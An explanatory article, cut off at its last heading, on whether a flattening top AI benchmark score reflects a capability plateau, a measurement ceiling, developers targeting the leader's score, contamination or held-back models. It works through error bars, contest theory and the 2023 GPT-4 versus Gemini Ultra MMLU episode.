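# When the best AI benchmark score stops rising: capability plateau or developers aiming at the leader's score?

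## What a flat best score can mean

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Someone runs a model on it, counts the share it gets right and publishes the percentage. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the best known, is a multiple-choice exam from 2020 that covers 57 subjects. Others consist of programming problems or hard mathematics. Benchmark developers intend these datasets for evaluation, not training, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many publish one set of questions for quick experiments and restrict access to another. Developers of private benchmarks publish no questions.

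The record score on a benchmark is the highest score achieved by any model released so far. Plotted over time, it forms a staircase that stays flat until a new release beats the old best. A release that takes the record from another model is a lead change, and the height of the step is the winning margin. The record score never falls, so a slowdown can only appear as a long flat stretch.

Forecasters extend such lines into the future, a method called trend extrapolation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, lists it among the main forecasting methods, along with expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. The method uses data that anyone can check, and similar extrapolations worked reasonably well for Moore's law in computer chips. But it assumes that past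 trends will continue, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. When the best score stops rising, forecasters therefore need other methods to work out why.

MMLU is the standard example of a best score that has flattened. GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020, against around 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. Since then, many leading models have scored in the high 80s, within a few points of each other. Sarma and colleagues say it is unclear whether this shows "genuine capability convergence or optimization toward a common target".

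The choice between a capability plateau and "optimization toward a common target" is too coarse. Developers' scores can converge while all of their models keep improving, if the benchmark leaves no room for higher scores, and "optimization toward a common target" covers two quite different kinds of behaviour. A benchmark ceiling here means a level at which the best score has stopped or nearly stopped rising, whatever the cause.

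### Five explanations

The simplest explanation for a flat best score is a capability plateau, meaning that the best models' underlying ability has stopped growing or is growing much more slowly. Many researchers have expected one. Sarma and colleagues describe researchers who think current designs lack causal reasoning and models of the world. Sarma and colleagues also cite an estimate that developers will use up the stock of good public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. But a plateau doesn't explain the MMLU results well, because scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and much harder set of expert questions, rose from about 8% for OpenAI's o1 to 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro while MMLU scores stayed close together.

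A flat best score may mean that the benchmark has reached its measurement ceiling, the highest score it can register. Errors in the questions or answer keys are common, and they put that ceiling below 100%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 43% for its first three tiers and 40% for the fourth. At those rates, even a mathematician who made no mistakes would have scored only about 57% on the first three tiers and 60% on the fourth.

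Developers may also be aiming at the leader's score, which means they base their training effort or a release decision on beating the current record by a little. Between November 17 and December 11, 2025, xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model, and each briefly claimed top positions before the next one overtook it. Deliberate leapfrogging would produce this pattern, but so would four equally fast companies releasing models as soon as they were ready.

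Narrow fitting is training or selection that raises a benchmark score more than it raises general ability. It can make the best score rise quickly and then flatten. Every developer can do it, and those who tune their models to the same questions and format make the same easy gains, end up with similar scores near the top, and have little left to gain this way. Narrow fitting can also hide a plateau by keeping scores rising slowly after ability has stopped improving.

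Finally, the record counts only released models, so it leaves out held-back models, which a developer has trained but not released, or has released only to selected users. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used, and they note that legal, regulatory or strategic reasons can delay wide use. Holding back a model can be part of aiming at the leader's score, as when a company keeps its best model in reserve until a rival takes the record. But a company may also withhold a model because it considers it too dangerous, without aiming at a rival's score.

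The five explanations lead to different expectations about evidence beyond the flat benchmark itself.

| Explanation | Newer, harder benchmarks | Private benchmarks | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability plateau | Record flat there too | Flat there too | Little better than released ones |
| Measurement ceiling | Record still rising | Rising, if the questions are hard enough and the key is sound | Stuck on this benchmark, ahead on others |
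| Aiming at the leader | Small steps wherever developers watch the record | No shortfall against public ones | Stronger, or easily made stronger |
| Narrow fitting | Lower scores than the old benchmark would suggest | Clear shortfall against comparable public ones | No particular expectation |
| Held-back models | Flat among released models, then a jump | Flat among released models, then a jump | Well above the record |

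Real cases will mix these. MMLU could easily have a faulty answer key and a crowd of models fitted to it.

### Two opposite kinds of targeting

Aiming at the leader's score and narrow fitting distort the record in opposite directions. Calling both "strategic targeting" because the developer has the benchmark in mind in each case would hide this difference.

Suppose the record on a benchmark is 87% and two developers each release a model that scores 88%. The first developer could have reached 93% with another month of training but stopped once it had the lead. The second trained its model on questions much like those in the test, and that model scores 80% on new questions of the same difficulty. The leaderboard shows a tie, but 88% overstates the second model's general ability. It also understates what the first developer could do, so a forecast based on the flat record would predict progress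 that is too slow.

Knowing only that developers target a benchmark therefore doesn't tell a forecaster whether to correct upward or downward. Winning margins, release dates and unreleased models can help show whether developers are aiming at the leader's score, while fresh or private questions can help show whether a model is narrowly fitted to the benchmark. A developer can also do both, by training its model for the benchmark just enough to take first place. In that case, 88% is a poor guide both to the model's ability and to what the developer could have built.

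### How much of a lead is noise

Before asking why a model beat the record by one point, it is worth asking whether it really did. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from all the questions that its makers might have asked. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

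where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has 164 problems. For a model that solves 88% of them, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 164), or about 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 83% to 93%. With 5,000 problems, the interval would extend less than one point either way.

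The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For two models near 88% on HumanEval, it is 3.6 points, so a winning margin below about 7 points could be luck. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because models tend to find the same questions hard. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold drops to about 5 points, which is still far more than a narrow win. The threshold rises when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text. On one reading benchmark, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored the grouping. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) argues for putting intervals on the ranks themselves.

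Some gaps between models' scores are too large to be noise. MMLU has around 16,000 questions, so a score in the high 80s has a standard error of about a quarter of a point. A gap of two or three points in that range is a real difference in performance on MMLU, though it may or may not reflect a difference in broader capability.

A record score also tends to be a lucky one, because it is the best of many noisy scores. If ten equally able models have scores with independent errors of 2.5 points, the best score will on average be almost 4 points above their true level, and an eleventh model of the same ability will have only a one-in-eleven chance of beating it. The actual effect is smaller because every model answers the same questions, so the errors are partly shared. But on a short benchmark, one lucky result can keep the record flat for a while even though the pace of progress hasn't changed.

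### Contamination

Contamination means that the training data contains test material. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of the questions as well as the questions themselves. It lists four routes: developers scrape the benchmark's own files from the web, scrape blog posts and worked solutions, fine-tune on collections of similar questions, or include the test items on purpose. Only the last is necessarily a deliberate attempt to raise the score. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people copy new benchmarks across forums and code repositories so fast that developers have difficulty keeping them out of the next training run.

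*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of closeness between training material and a benchmark: exact copies, items with the same meaning, and items drawn from the same distribution, as when a developer trains on one random half of a benchmark and tests on the other. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) adds a route to narrow fitting that needs no leaked text. When a whole field keeps whichever techniques do well on a popular benchmark, the techniques come to suit that benchmark, even if nobody cheats.

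Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing MMLU answer option 57% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4 may have seen MMLU questions in training, but it does not measure how many points any such exposure added to its score.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured such an effect directly. He built 2,048 families of small database and Python tasks, each with four possible answers, where the right one depended on a private fact that no model could work out. For each model and programming domain, he trained two add-ons, one on the facts for half of the tasks and the other on the facts for the rest, so that every task was scored both with an add-on that had seen its fact and with one that had not. Without the fact, the models scored about 25%, which is chance. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the type of task. The gain was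 almost unchanged when Singh reworded the tasks, and stayed between 2.8 and 5.6 points when he changed their structure.

Searching training data for word-for-word copies will therefore miss some of the damage. But this result doesn't justify subtracting 3 to 11 points from a published score, because Singh's tasks were impossible without the leak and his training data repeated each record 32 times. On an ordinary benchmark, a strong model would have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway.

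### Putting models on one scale

Telling a plateau from a measurement ceiling requires comparisons across benchmarks of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a method for this, and Epoch AI uses it to publish the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It gives each model a single capability number and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope:

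score = sigmoid( slope × (capability − difficulty) )

The sigmoid is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model's capability must rise by about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

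These numbers come from a statistical program that looks for the values that best fit all the published scores at once, currently for 264 models and 59 benchmarks. The fit is possible because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks. It uses no release dates or computing power figures, so a rising trend in the index does not come from an assumption of progress. Before the fit, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero and, where it knows a benchmark's error rate, so that the highest achievable score counts as one. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

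Now take two models at 150 and 160, a gap half as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. On an easy benchmark with difficulty 130 and slope 0.21, the formula gives

- sigmoid(0.21 × 20) = 98.5% for the weaker model
- sigmoid(0.21 × 30) = 99.8% for the stronger one.

With 164 questions, that difference is too small to distinguish from chance. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 155, the same two models would score 26% and 74%.

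Real scores follow the curve only roughly. In an earlier fit of the index, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 mini 144.1 on its high reasoning setting and GPT-5 150.0 on its medium setting. Both scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, but on FrontierMath GPT-5 mini scored 20% and GPT-5 scored 25%. Chance probably contributed to the tie, because 87% is still below the flat top of the curve.

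The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* inverts the formula to estimate how precisely a score reveals capability. A score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier determines a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within about 4. The post says its assumption of constant noise fits badly near the extremes, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, ability can grow a lot while the best score stays flat near the top of an easy benchmark.

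A flat ECI would be much better evidence of a plateau, but the index has weaknesses too. It assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues concede is not true. Claude models, for example, did better than their capability number predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The index also inherits any flaws in the benchmark scores it combines, which is a more serious problem for the question of targeting. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index can overestimate some models because their developers optimise for certain benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers who publish their models' weights do this more aggressively.

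## What theory predicts when developers compete for first place

A developer that takes first place on a well-known benchmark gets publicity that second place doesn't bring, even if the two scores are a fraction of a point apart. Economists call such a jump in reward a notch. As Kleven explains in *Bunching* (2016), notches give people and firms a reason to bunch on the better side of the threshold, and economists first used this bunching to study how people respond to taxes. *Buenas Notches*, a review of tax notches, also mentions employment contracts that pay a bonus for reaching a target. A record score is an unusual target because it rises every time someone beats it.

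### A prize for passing the leader

A toy model shows what such a prize does. Its numbers are made up for illustration and come from no published study. A developer picks an ability level x for its next model, and the benchmark measures that level accurately. Each unit of ability earns 10 from customers. Training costs x²/2, so each unit costs more than the one before. Passing the current leader, at level L, earns a prize of 2:

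payoff = 10x − x²/2, plus 2 if x > L

Without the prize, the developer chooses an ability level of 10, where a little more ability would add as much to its costs as to its earnings. Any other level x lowers its payoff by (x − 10)²/2. Choosing 11 lowers it by 0.5, and choosing 12 lowers it by 2, the full value of the prize.

| Leader's level L | Cost of passing | Developer's choice | Winning margin |
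|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 10.5 | 0.125 | Just above 10.5 | Close to 0 |
| 11.5 | 1.125 | Just above 11.5 | Close to 0 |
| 12.5 | 3.125 | 10 | None, the record stands |

When the leader's score is between 10 and 12, the developer pushes its own score just above it. When the leader's score is above 12, the developer gives up on the prize and goes back to 10.

Suppose five developers face a record of 12 and, without a prize, would choose scores of 9, 10.5, 11, 11.5 and 13, because some earn more from ability than others. With the prize, the middle three move up to just above 12. The lowest stays at 9, because raising its score by 3 units would cost 4.5, more than the prize is worth. The highest would win at 13 anyway. The scores therefore bunch just above the old record, with none between 10 and 12.

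The prize doesn't make any developer do less, either. The developer at 13 doesn't stop at 12.1, because the remaining 0.9 still earns more than it costs. Two developers that would both have chosen 10 will pass each other in tiny steps until the record reaches 12. The record then stays flat, but it is 2 units higher than it would have been without the prize. If better methods then raise the level that both would choose to 11, the record climbs to 13, again in tiny steps. Narrow wins are therefore compatible with progress at full speed, since ten margins of 0.1 raise the record as much as one margin of 1.

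Real developers can't place a score this precisely, because they don't know exactly how a training run will turn out or what a rival will release next week. Suppose the leader is at 11 and the developer's final level varies randomly around its target, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Its best target is then about 11.33, which gives it a 91% chance of winning. With a standard deviation of 1, its best target is 10.78, below the record, and it wins 41% of the time. Its results are then too spread out to form a visible bunch.

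*Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) notes that the basic theory predicts a sharp spike in incomes at some tax thresholds and an empty gap beside others, while real incomes form a blurred hump and partly fill the gap. Benchmark data will be at least as blurred. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. So the absence of a clean gap wouldn't show that developers ignore the leader.

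Narrow wins and long flat stretches also arise without any strategy. If developers drew their scores at random from one unchanging distribution, a hundred draws would produce only about five records on average, counting the first. *Scaling Exponent for Incremental Records* (2013) describes this logarithmic growth in the number of records. Margins also shrink when scores have an upper limit. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 100, each new record would on average halve the remaining distance to 100. Small margins are therefore evidence of aiming at the leader's score only if they are smaller, or more tightly bunched, than chance and the shrinking room for improvement would make them.

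### When aiming at the leader would flatten the record

A prize for first place makes developers try harder, so it can't by itself explain why the best score stops rising. It could do so only if developers also gained almost nothing from ability beyond what they need to lead, or gained more from it later than now.

The result changes if customers in the toy model pay for ability only up to the level of the current record, perhaps because they want the top model and can't tell how far ahead it is. With the record at 7, the developer stops just above 7, although under the original payoffs it would have gone on to 10. The next developer also stops just above the record. If monthly releases each add 0.1, the record takes 30 months to reach 10, and the slow rise would look very much like a capability plateau even though any of the developers could have reached 10 at once.

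This is more plausible for a single benchmark than for ability in general. A few more points on a familiar benchmark may impress nobody, but a model that can finish jobs its rivals can't will usually attract buyers. A developer that keeps improving its model for those buyers will tend to raise its benchmark score too, even if it isn't trying to. The top score can stay flat in this way only if the benchmark measures something that customers don't value and that general training doesn't improve much.

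Alternatively, the developer may save ability for later. Suppose it has already trained a model at 14 and the record is 11. If it releases that model now, it collects one prize of 2. If it releases versions at 12, 13 and 14 in turn, and each new record brings its own round of publicity, it collects 6. But it also gives up what the better model would have earned in the meantime, and it gives rivals a chance to compete. A rival that would choose 11.5 on its own can stretch to 13.5 at most, so it can beat a record of 12 but not one of 14. Saving is most worthwhile when the prize is for each new record (rather than for each month in the lead), when rivals are well behind, or when a release would help them catch up.

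### When developers can only train for the test

In the toy model, a developer could raise its score only by building a better model. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, instead assume that each developer has a model of fixed ability and chooses how much to train it for the benchmark. More ability and more training both raise the score, but training helps less and less until the score levels off. Each developer's reward depends only on its rank.

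Each developer's choice depends on the cost of just overtaking the next model up. Suppose two models score 86% and 85% without training for the test, first place is worth 2 more than second, and the weaker model's developer can gain slightly more than a point at a cost of 1. It does so and takes the lead. The other developer then trains its own model a little for the test and takes the lead back. They keep overtaking each other until doing so again would cost more than 2. The trailing developer then has no reason to train for the test, since second place is worth the same without it. Once it stops, the leader can stop too, and the scores return to 86% and 85%.

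Chen and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Unless developers choose at random, the only possible stable outcome is that nobody trains for the test, and it is stable only if passing the next model always costs at least as much as the higher rank earns. When the competition settles, it ranks the models in the right order. But it may never settle, and developers may keep spending on small gains that give nobody a better model.

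Overtaking a competitor takes the least effort where scores are already close together. Chen and colleagues give MMLU as an example, along with Humanity's Last Exam in its early days, when every model did badly. Close scores give developers a reason to train for the test, even if something else originally brought the scores together. Evidence that developers now train for MMLU would therefore not show why its best score stopped rising.

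To estimate how little training a developer needs to overtake a rival, the researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. According to curves fitted to the results, 18 training steps of eight examples each were enough to change the ranking. They propose tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same amount of training for the benchmark before scoring it. If that training lasted 3,000 steps, a developer would need another 384,668 to change the ranking. That number extrapolates far beyond the data, but it makes sense that the developer would need more steps, because a model that has already made most of the available gain has little left to make. The procedure takes extra computing power, and its scores don't separate what a model can do from how well it adapts. The theory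 also leaves out noisy scores and uncertainty about rivals, both of which would make it harder to win by a tiny margin.

Most developers can work on a model's real ability and on its test score at the same time. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model a contest with both kinds of effort. Creative effort raises scores more for abler contestants, while mechanical effort, such as trying out many settings, raises everyone's score equally. They prove that competition makes weaker contestants, but not stronger ones, put more into mechanical effort than they would alone. They also used a language model to count creative and mechanical techniques in nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. Stronger contestants made about 50% more creative effort than weaker ones and about the same mechanical effort.

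The Kaggle data fit the theory but don't test its main claim, because every script came from a competition and there is no comparison group. The contestants were also people, not AI companies. If the result carries over to AI companies, narrow fitting should raise the scores of the developers chasing the leader more than the leader's own. Their scores would then cluster close to the record, while the record itself would change little.

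The two theories disagree about the effect of big prizes for the winner. Qiu and colleagues find that steeper rewards bring out more creative effort and reduce the problem. In the model of Chen and colleagues, winner-take-all rewards concentrate the temptation to overtake among developers at the top of the table. The results differ because Chen and colleagues hold ability fixed, so a larger prize can only lead developers to train more for the test. That is a fair description of a developer's options over the few weeks before a release, but not over a year.

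Developers can also climb a ranking by other means, such as entering many variants of one model, a tactic that *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) examines. But to train for a test, a developer needs to know roughly what is in it. Truong, Wang and colleagues show in *Strategic Evaluation* that a fixed, published set of tasks gives developers no reason to improve at anything outside it. If the evaluator instead draws hidden tasks at random, a developer does best by improving at everything that might come up.

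The protection weakens as developers learn what kinds of tasks the evaluator uses. In Truong and colleagues' model, the worst-case harm is proportional to m/(m + N), where N is the number of possible tasks and m is the number revealed so far. If an evaluator reveals 10 out of 1,000 tasks each month, the harm can reach 9% of its maximum after 10 months and half of it after 100. An old private benchmark therefore deserves less trust than a new one. A private benchmark also makes it hard for a developer to check before release whether its model has passed the record, so narrow wins there are unlikely to come from aiming just above the leader's score.

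### Competing to win comparisons

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, study a model with a smoother reward. Each developer divides its investment among several capabilities, such as coding and mathematics. A production function, which can differ between developers, turns the investment into ability. The developer's payoff is its average chance of beating a rival, minus what it spends:

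payoff = average over rivals of [ sum over capabilities of weight × σ(own ability − rival's ability) ] − cost

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns a lead into a chance of winning. With the sigmoid used for the ECI, two equal models each win half of their comparisons. A model that leads by 1 unit wins 73%, by 2 units 88% and by 3 units 95%. The first unit of lead adds 23 percentage points and the third only 7, so a leader gains less and less from extending its lead. This is a mild version of the condition under which aiming at the leader could slow the rise of the record score. But because the curve is symmetric, a developer 3 units behind also gains only 7 points from its next unit, so the reward alone doesn't make developers' scores converge.

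The competition has a stable outcome if the reward curve is gentle and returns to investment diminish fast enough. Raman and colleagues also work through a case with two developers and a curve close to an all-or-nothing prize. A tie isn't stable, because each developer gains by edging ahead. If one has invested some amount and the other nothing, the second gains by investing twice as much as the first. As in the model of Chen and colleagues, a sharp reward leads developers to keep leapfrogging each other without reaching a stable outcome.

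If two developers have the same production function, meaning they turn investment into ability in the same way, there is a stable outcome in which they invest the same amounts and build equally able models with the same strengths. If their production functions are nearly the same, the results are nearly the same, provided that small changes don't upset the balance. Developers with different strengths can build different models. In one example, each of two developers is four times as productive as the other in one capability, and each invests only in the capability it is better at. In another example, though, two developers with very different production functions end up with almost identical profiles, because their shared test gives 65% of the weight to one capability and both can produce it.

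Diminishing returns can narrow the gaps in overall ability between developers. Suppose ability is the natural logarithm of one plus total investment, and one developer has invested 10 and another 20. Their abilities are 2.4 and 3.0. If each invests another 100, their abilities rise to 4.7 and 4.8. Both have improved a great deal while the gap has shrunk from 0.65 to 0.09, so similar ability among the leading developers doesn't imply a capability plateau.

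However, the result depends on how investment grows. If both developers keep doubling their total investment, the gap between them settles at about 0.69 and never closes. Raman and colleagues prove that gaps disappear if returns diminish towards zero and trailing developers keep gaining enough relative to how far behind they are, but they don't expect competition to guarantee this. The reward in their model also has a fixed maximum, which limits what a developer will spend in each period. AI companies have raised their spending enormously, so diminishing returns alone can't guarantee convergence.

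#### The Arena data

Raman and colleagues compared these ideas with ratings from LM Arena, a site where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The data cover 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

Raman and colleagues studied 12 developers. Each time a developer got a new top model, they compared its gain in each of eight categories with how far the old model had trailed the best rival in that category. The catch-up coefficient was 0.48, meaning that where the old model had trailed by 10 points more, the new model gained 4.8 points more. Chance produces some of this pattern, because a model rated too low by bad luck appears to trail by more, and its successor then appears to gain more. Raman and colleagues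 corrected for this, and a check on 116,257 votes put the chance effect at only about 0.10.

Although this could reflect aiming at the leader, the developers seem to have repaired their own weak spots regardless of how strong the best rival was. A developer can trail because its own model is weak or because a rival is unusually strong, and when Raman and colleagues separated the two, the rival's strength had no clear predictive value. Its coefficient was −0.08, with a 95% interval from about −0.31 to 0.15. It would be close to 1 if developers set out to land just above the best rival in each category. This is evidence against aiming at the leader's score within categories. It is weaker evidence about the overall record, because some of the 12 developers may have been too far behind to take the lead, and because a company could time a release by a rival's overall score without matching it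 category by category.

The top of the table also became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61% and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so the crowding wasn't just due to a few companies releasing many versions.

Growth in the number of models would account for part of the change. The 10th-best of 300 models is closer to the top than the 10th-best of 100, even if abilities are distributed the same way. If that distribution is normal, going from 100 to 300 models would shrink the gap between the leader and the 10th model by about 15%, and the gap between the leader and the 50th by about a quarter. Raman and colleagues found much larger falls, so most of the crowding is probably real. But the gaps could shrink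 whether the leader kept improving or stopped, so they don't show whether the models are progressing together or have reached a shared plateau.

Raman and colleagues also studied model use on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader handled 70% of the text. But use also spread across more developers. Their effective number, which gives more weight to developers with larger shares, grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Being near the top evidently matters a lot, but being first seems to matter less than a winner-take-all model assumes, at least on a service that makes it easy to switch. A smaller prize for first place gives developers less reason to chase it.

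The paper cautions that its results don't show that leaderboards cause any of this. Competition and model development change together, and there is no comparison group of developers who work without leaderboards.

### Shared ideas, money and computing power

In a rival explanation that doesn't depend on leaderboards, the leading developers build similarly capable models at about the same time because they compete hard, draw on much the same ideas and research directions, and have roughly similar access to capital and computing power. Some people in the industry compare this to the four-minute mile, which Roger Bannister was the first to run, in 1954, and several others ran within two years. Soon after OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers, several other developers released models of the same kind, some with open weights.

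Under this account, the companies have what Raman and colleagues call similar production functions. This can explain the close finishes of late 2025 without deliberate leapfrogging. Companies with the same resources can still reach the same overall level with different strengths. In the Arena data, 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category were consistently above or consistently below what the developer's overall level would suggest. Anthropic's models, for example, were always relatively weak in the English category.

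Shared causes explain why scores are close together, but not why the best one stops rising. Runners kept lowering the mile record after Bannister. If the best score has also stopped rising, something else must be holding it down, whether a slowdown that affects every developer, a measurement ceiling or a decision to hold back.

Developers whose scores are close because they share ideas and resources should also be close on private benchmarks and on ones that nobody advertises. If they are instead aiming at the leader's score, the gaps should be smallest on benchmarks where they can see that score. The two explanations also predict different response times. A company with a stronger model in reserve can respond to a rival within days or weeks, while one that has to learn a new technique and train a model with it will usually take months.

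### What each explanation predicts

Small winning margins are poor evidence on their own, because a plateau, a measurement ceiling, aiming at the leader's score and narrow fitting to the test can all produce them. How quickly rivals respond to a new top score is better evidence, but a fast response could come from a stronger model held in reserve or from a few days of training for the test. Extra computing power can help separate these explanations. It should raise scores on many benchmarks if a developer has been holding back, mainly the targeted score if the developer spends it on training for the test, and hardly any score if ability has reached a plateau.

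| Explanation | Winning margins | Rivals' response times | Private benchmarks | Extra compute | Held-back models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability plateau | Small on every benchmark | Slow, since nobody has much more to offer | Flat there too | Little gain anywhere | Little better than released ones |
| Measurement ceiling | Small here, larger on harder benchmarks | No particular pattern here, normal pace on harder benchmarks | Rising, if the questions are hard enough and the key is sound | No gain here, clear gains on harder benchmarks | Stuck here, ahead on others |
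| Aiming at the leader | Bunched just above the old record, with few scores just below it | Fast, if developers keep ability in reserve | No shortfall, and less bunching | Ready gains, on other benchmarks too | Stronger, or easily made stronger |
| Narrow fitting | Shrinking as the easy gains run out | Fast, since a little training for the test is enough | Clear shortfall against comparable public ones | Large gain here and little elsewhere, if spent on the test | No particular expectation |
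| Held-back models | None for a long time, then a large one | Fast if the developer was waiting for a rival, slow if it was worried about safety | Flat among released models, then a jump | Gains that appear first in unreleased models | Well above the record |

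## The year after GPT-4: a case whose outcome is known

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and for about a year no rival clearly beat it. In early 2024, people argued about whether AI had reached a plateau, and later models have settled part of that argument.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the model's MMLU score as 86.4%, 11.2 points above the previous best of 75.2%. OpenAI tested GPT-4 "5-shot", meaning that each prompt began with five example questions and their answers. It did not disclose the model's size or training compute, citing competition and safety.

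Other developers stayed well behind GPT-4 for most of 2023. Google's PaLM 2 scored 78.4%, Anthropic's Claude 2 78.5%, and Inflection AI's Inflection-2 79.6%. In December, Google's *Gemini* (2023) reported a headline figure of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra, just above the 89.8% that MMLU's developers had estimated for human experts.

Google got that figure with a different kind of prompting. Gemini Ultra answered each question 32 times and wrote out its reasoning each time, a technique called chain of thought. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, Google counted the most common one. Otherwise it counted the answer the model gave without any reasoning. GPT-4 scored 87.29% when Google tested it the same way. With plain 5-shot prompts, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, 2.7 points below GPT-4's 86.4%. The 32-answer method added 6.3 points to Gemini Ultra's score and only 0.9 to GPT-4's, which put Gemini Ultra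 ahead.

Microsoft replied on December 12 with *Steering at the Frontier*, in which three of its researchers spent a couple of days improving GPT-4's prompts for the benchmarks Google had chosen for Gemini Ultra. Combining five answers per question gave 89.1% on MMLU, and combining 20 gave 89.56%. They then extended the method again, explicitly to set a record, and reached 90.10%, which beat Google by 0.06 points, or about eight questions. Of everything in this episode, this looks the most like aiming at the leader's score. But Microsoft was improving prompts, not training a model, so its win doesn't show how good a model OpenAI could have built.

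Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. In the 5-shot comparison in Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, Opus scored 86.8%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. The record for plain prompting had risen by 0.4 points in a year.

### Whether Claude 3 Opus was really ahead

Developers report MMLU scores on a test set of roughly 14,000 questions, so a lead of 0.4 points comes to about 56 questions. By Miller's formula, each score has a standard error of about 0.29 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.41. The lead would have to reach 0.8 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the threshold would fall to just under 0.6 points, and the correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 for a lead of 0.4 to be significant. Opus and GPT-4 were effectively tied, but Gemini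 Ultra's deficit of 2.7 points is far too large to be due to chance.

Anthropic also compared Opus mainly with the original GPT-4. It acknowledged in a footnote that researchers had reported higher scores for a newer version. Microsoft's post contains such scores for GPT-4-1106, which OpenAI released in November 2023.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 in Anthropic's table | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4-1106 |
|---|---|---|---|
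| MMLU, plain 5-shot | 86.4% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| MMLU, more elaborate prompts | – | 88.2% | 90.1% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 95.3% | 95.4% | – |
| DROP (reading) | 80.9 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed tasks) | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics), no examples | 42.5% | 60.1% | 68.4% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 67.0% | 84.9% | 87.8% |
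| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 35.7% | 50.4% | – |

With Microsoft's prompts, GPT-4-1106 beat Opus on all six benchmarks on which Microsoft tested it. (For HellaSwag, Microsoft reused an older GPT-4 figure from Google's report.) Some of these leads are small, and the 2.9 points on a test as short as HumanEval could easily be luck. Some of the other leads may come from the prompts. But the 8.3-point lead on MATH is hard to dismiss, and nothing in these results suggests that Opus was ahead overall. On MMLU, the order depends on the prompts. Opus led by 0.4 points with plain prompts, and GPT-4-1106 led by 1.9 when each model had its best reported method.

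A chart of MMLU records during 2023 would rise from 86.4% to 90.1% if it ignored differences in prompting, but would be flat if it included only plain 5-shot results. A forecaster has to choose one method and use it consistently. The flat line is the better guide here because the extra points came largely from prompting methods that used more computation per question.

### What people made of it at the time

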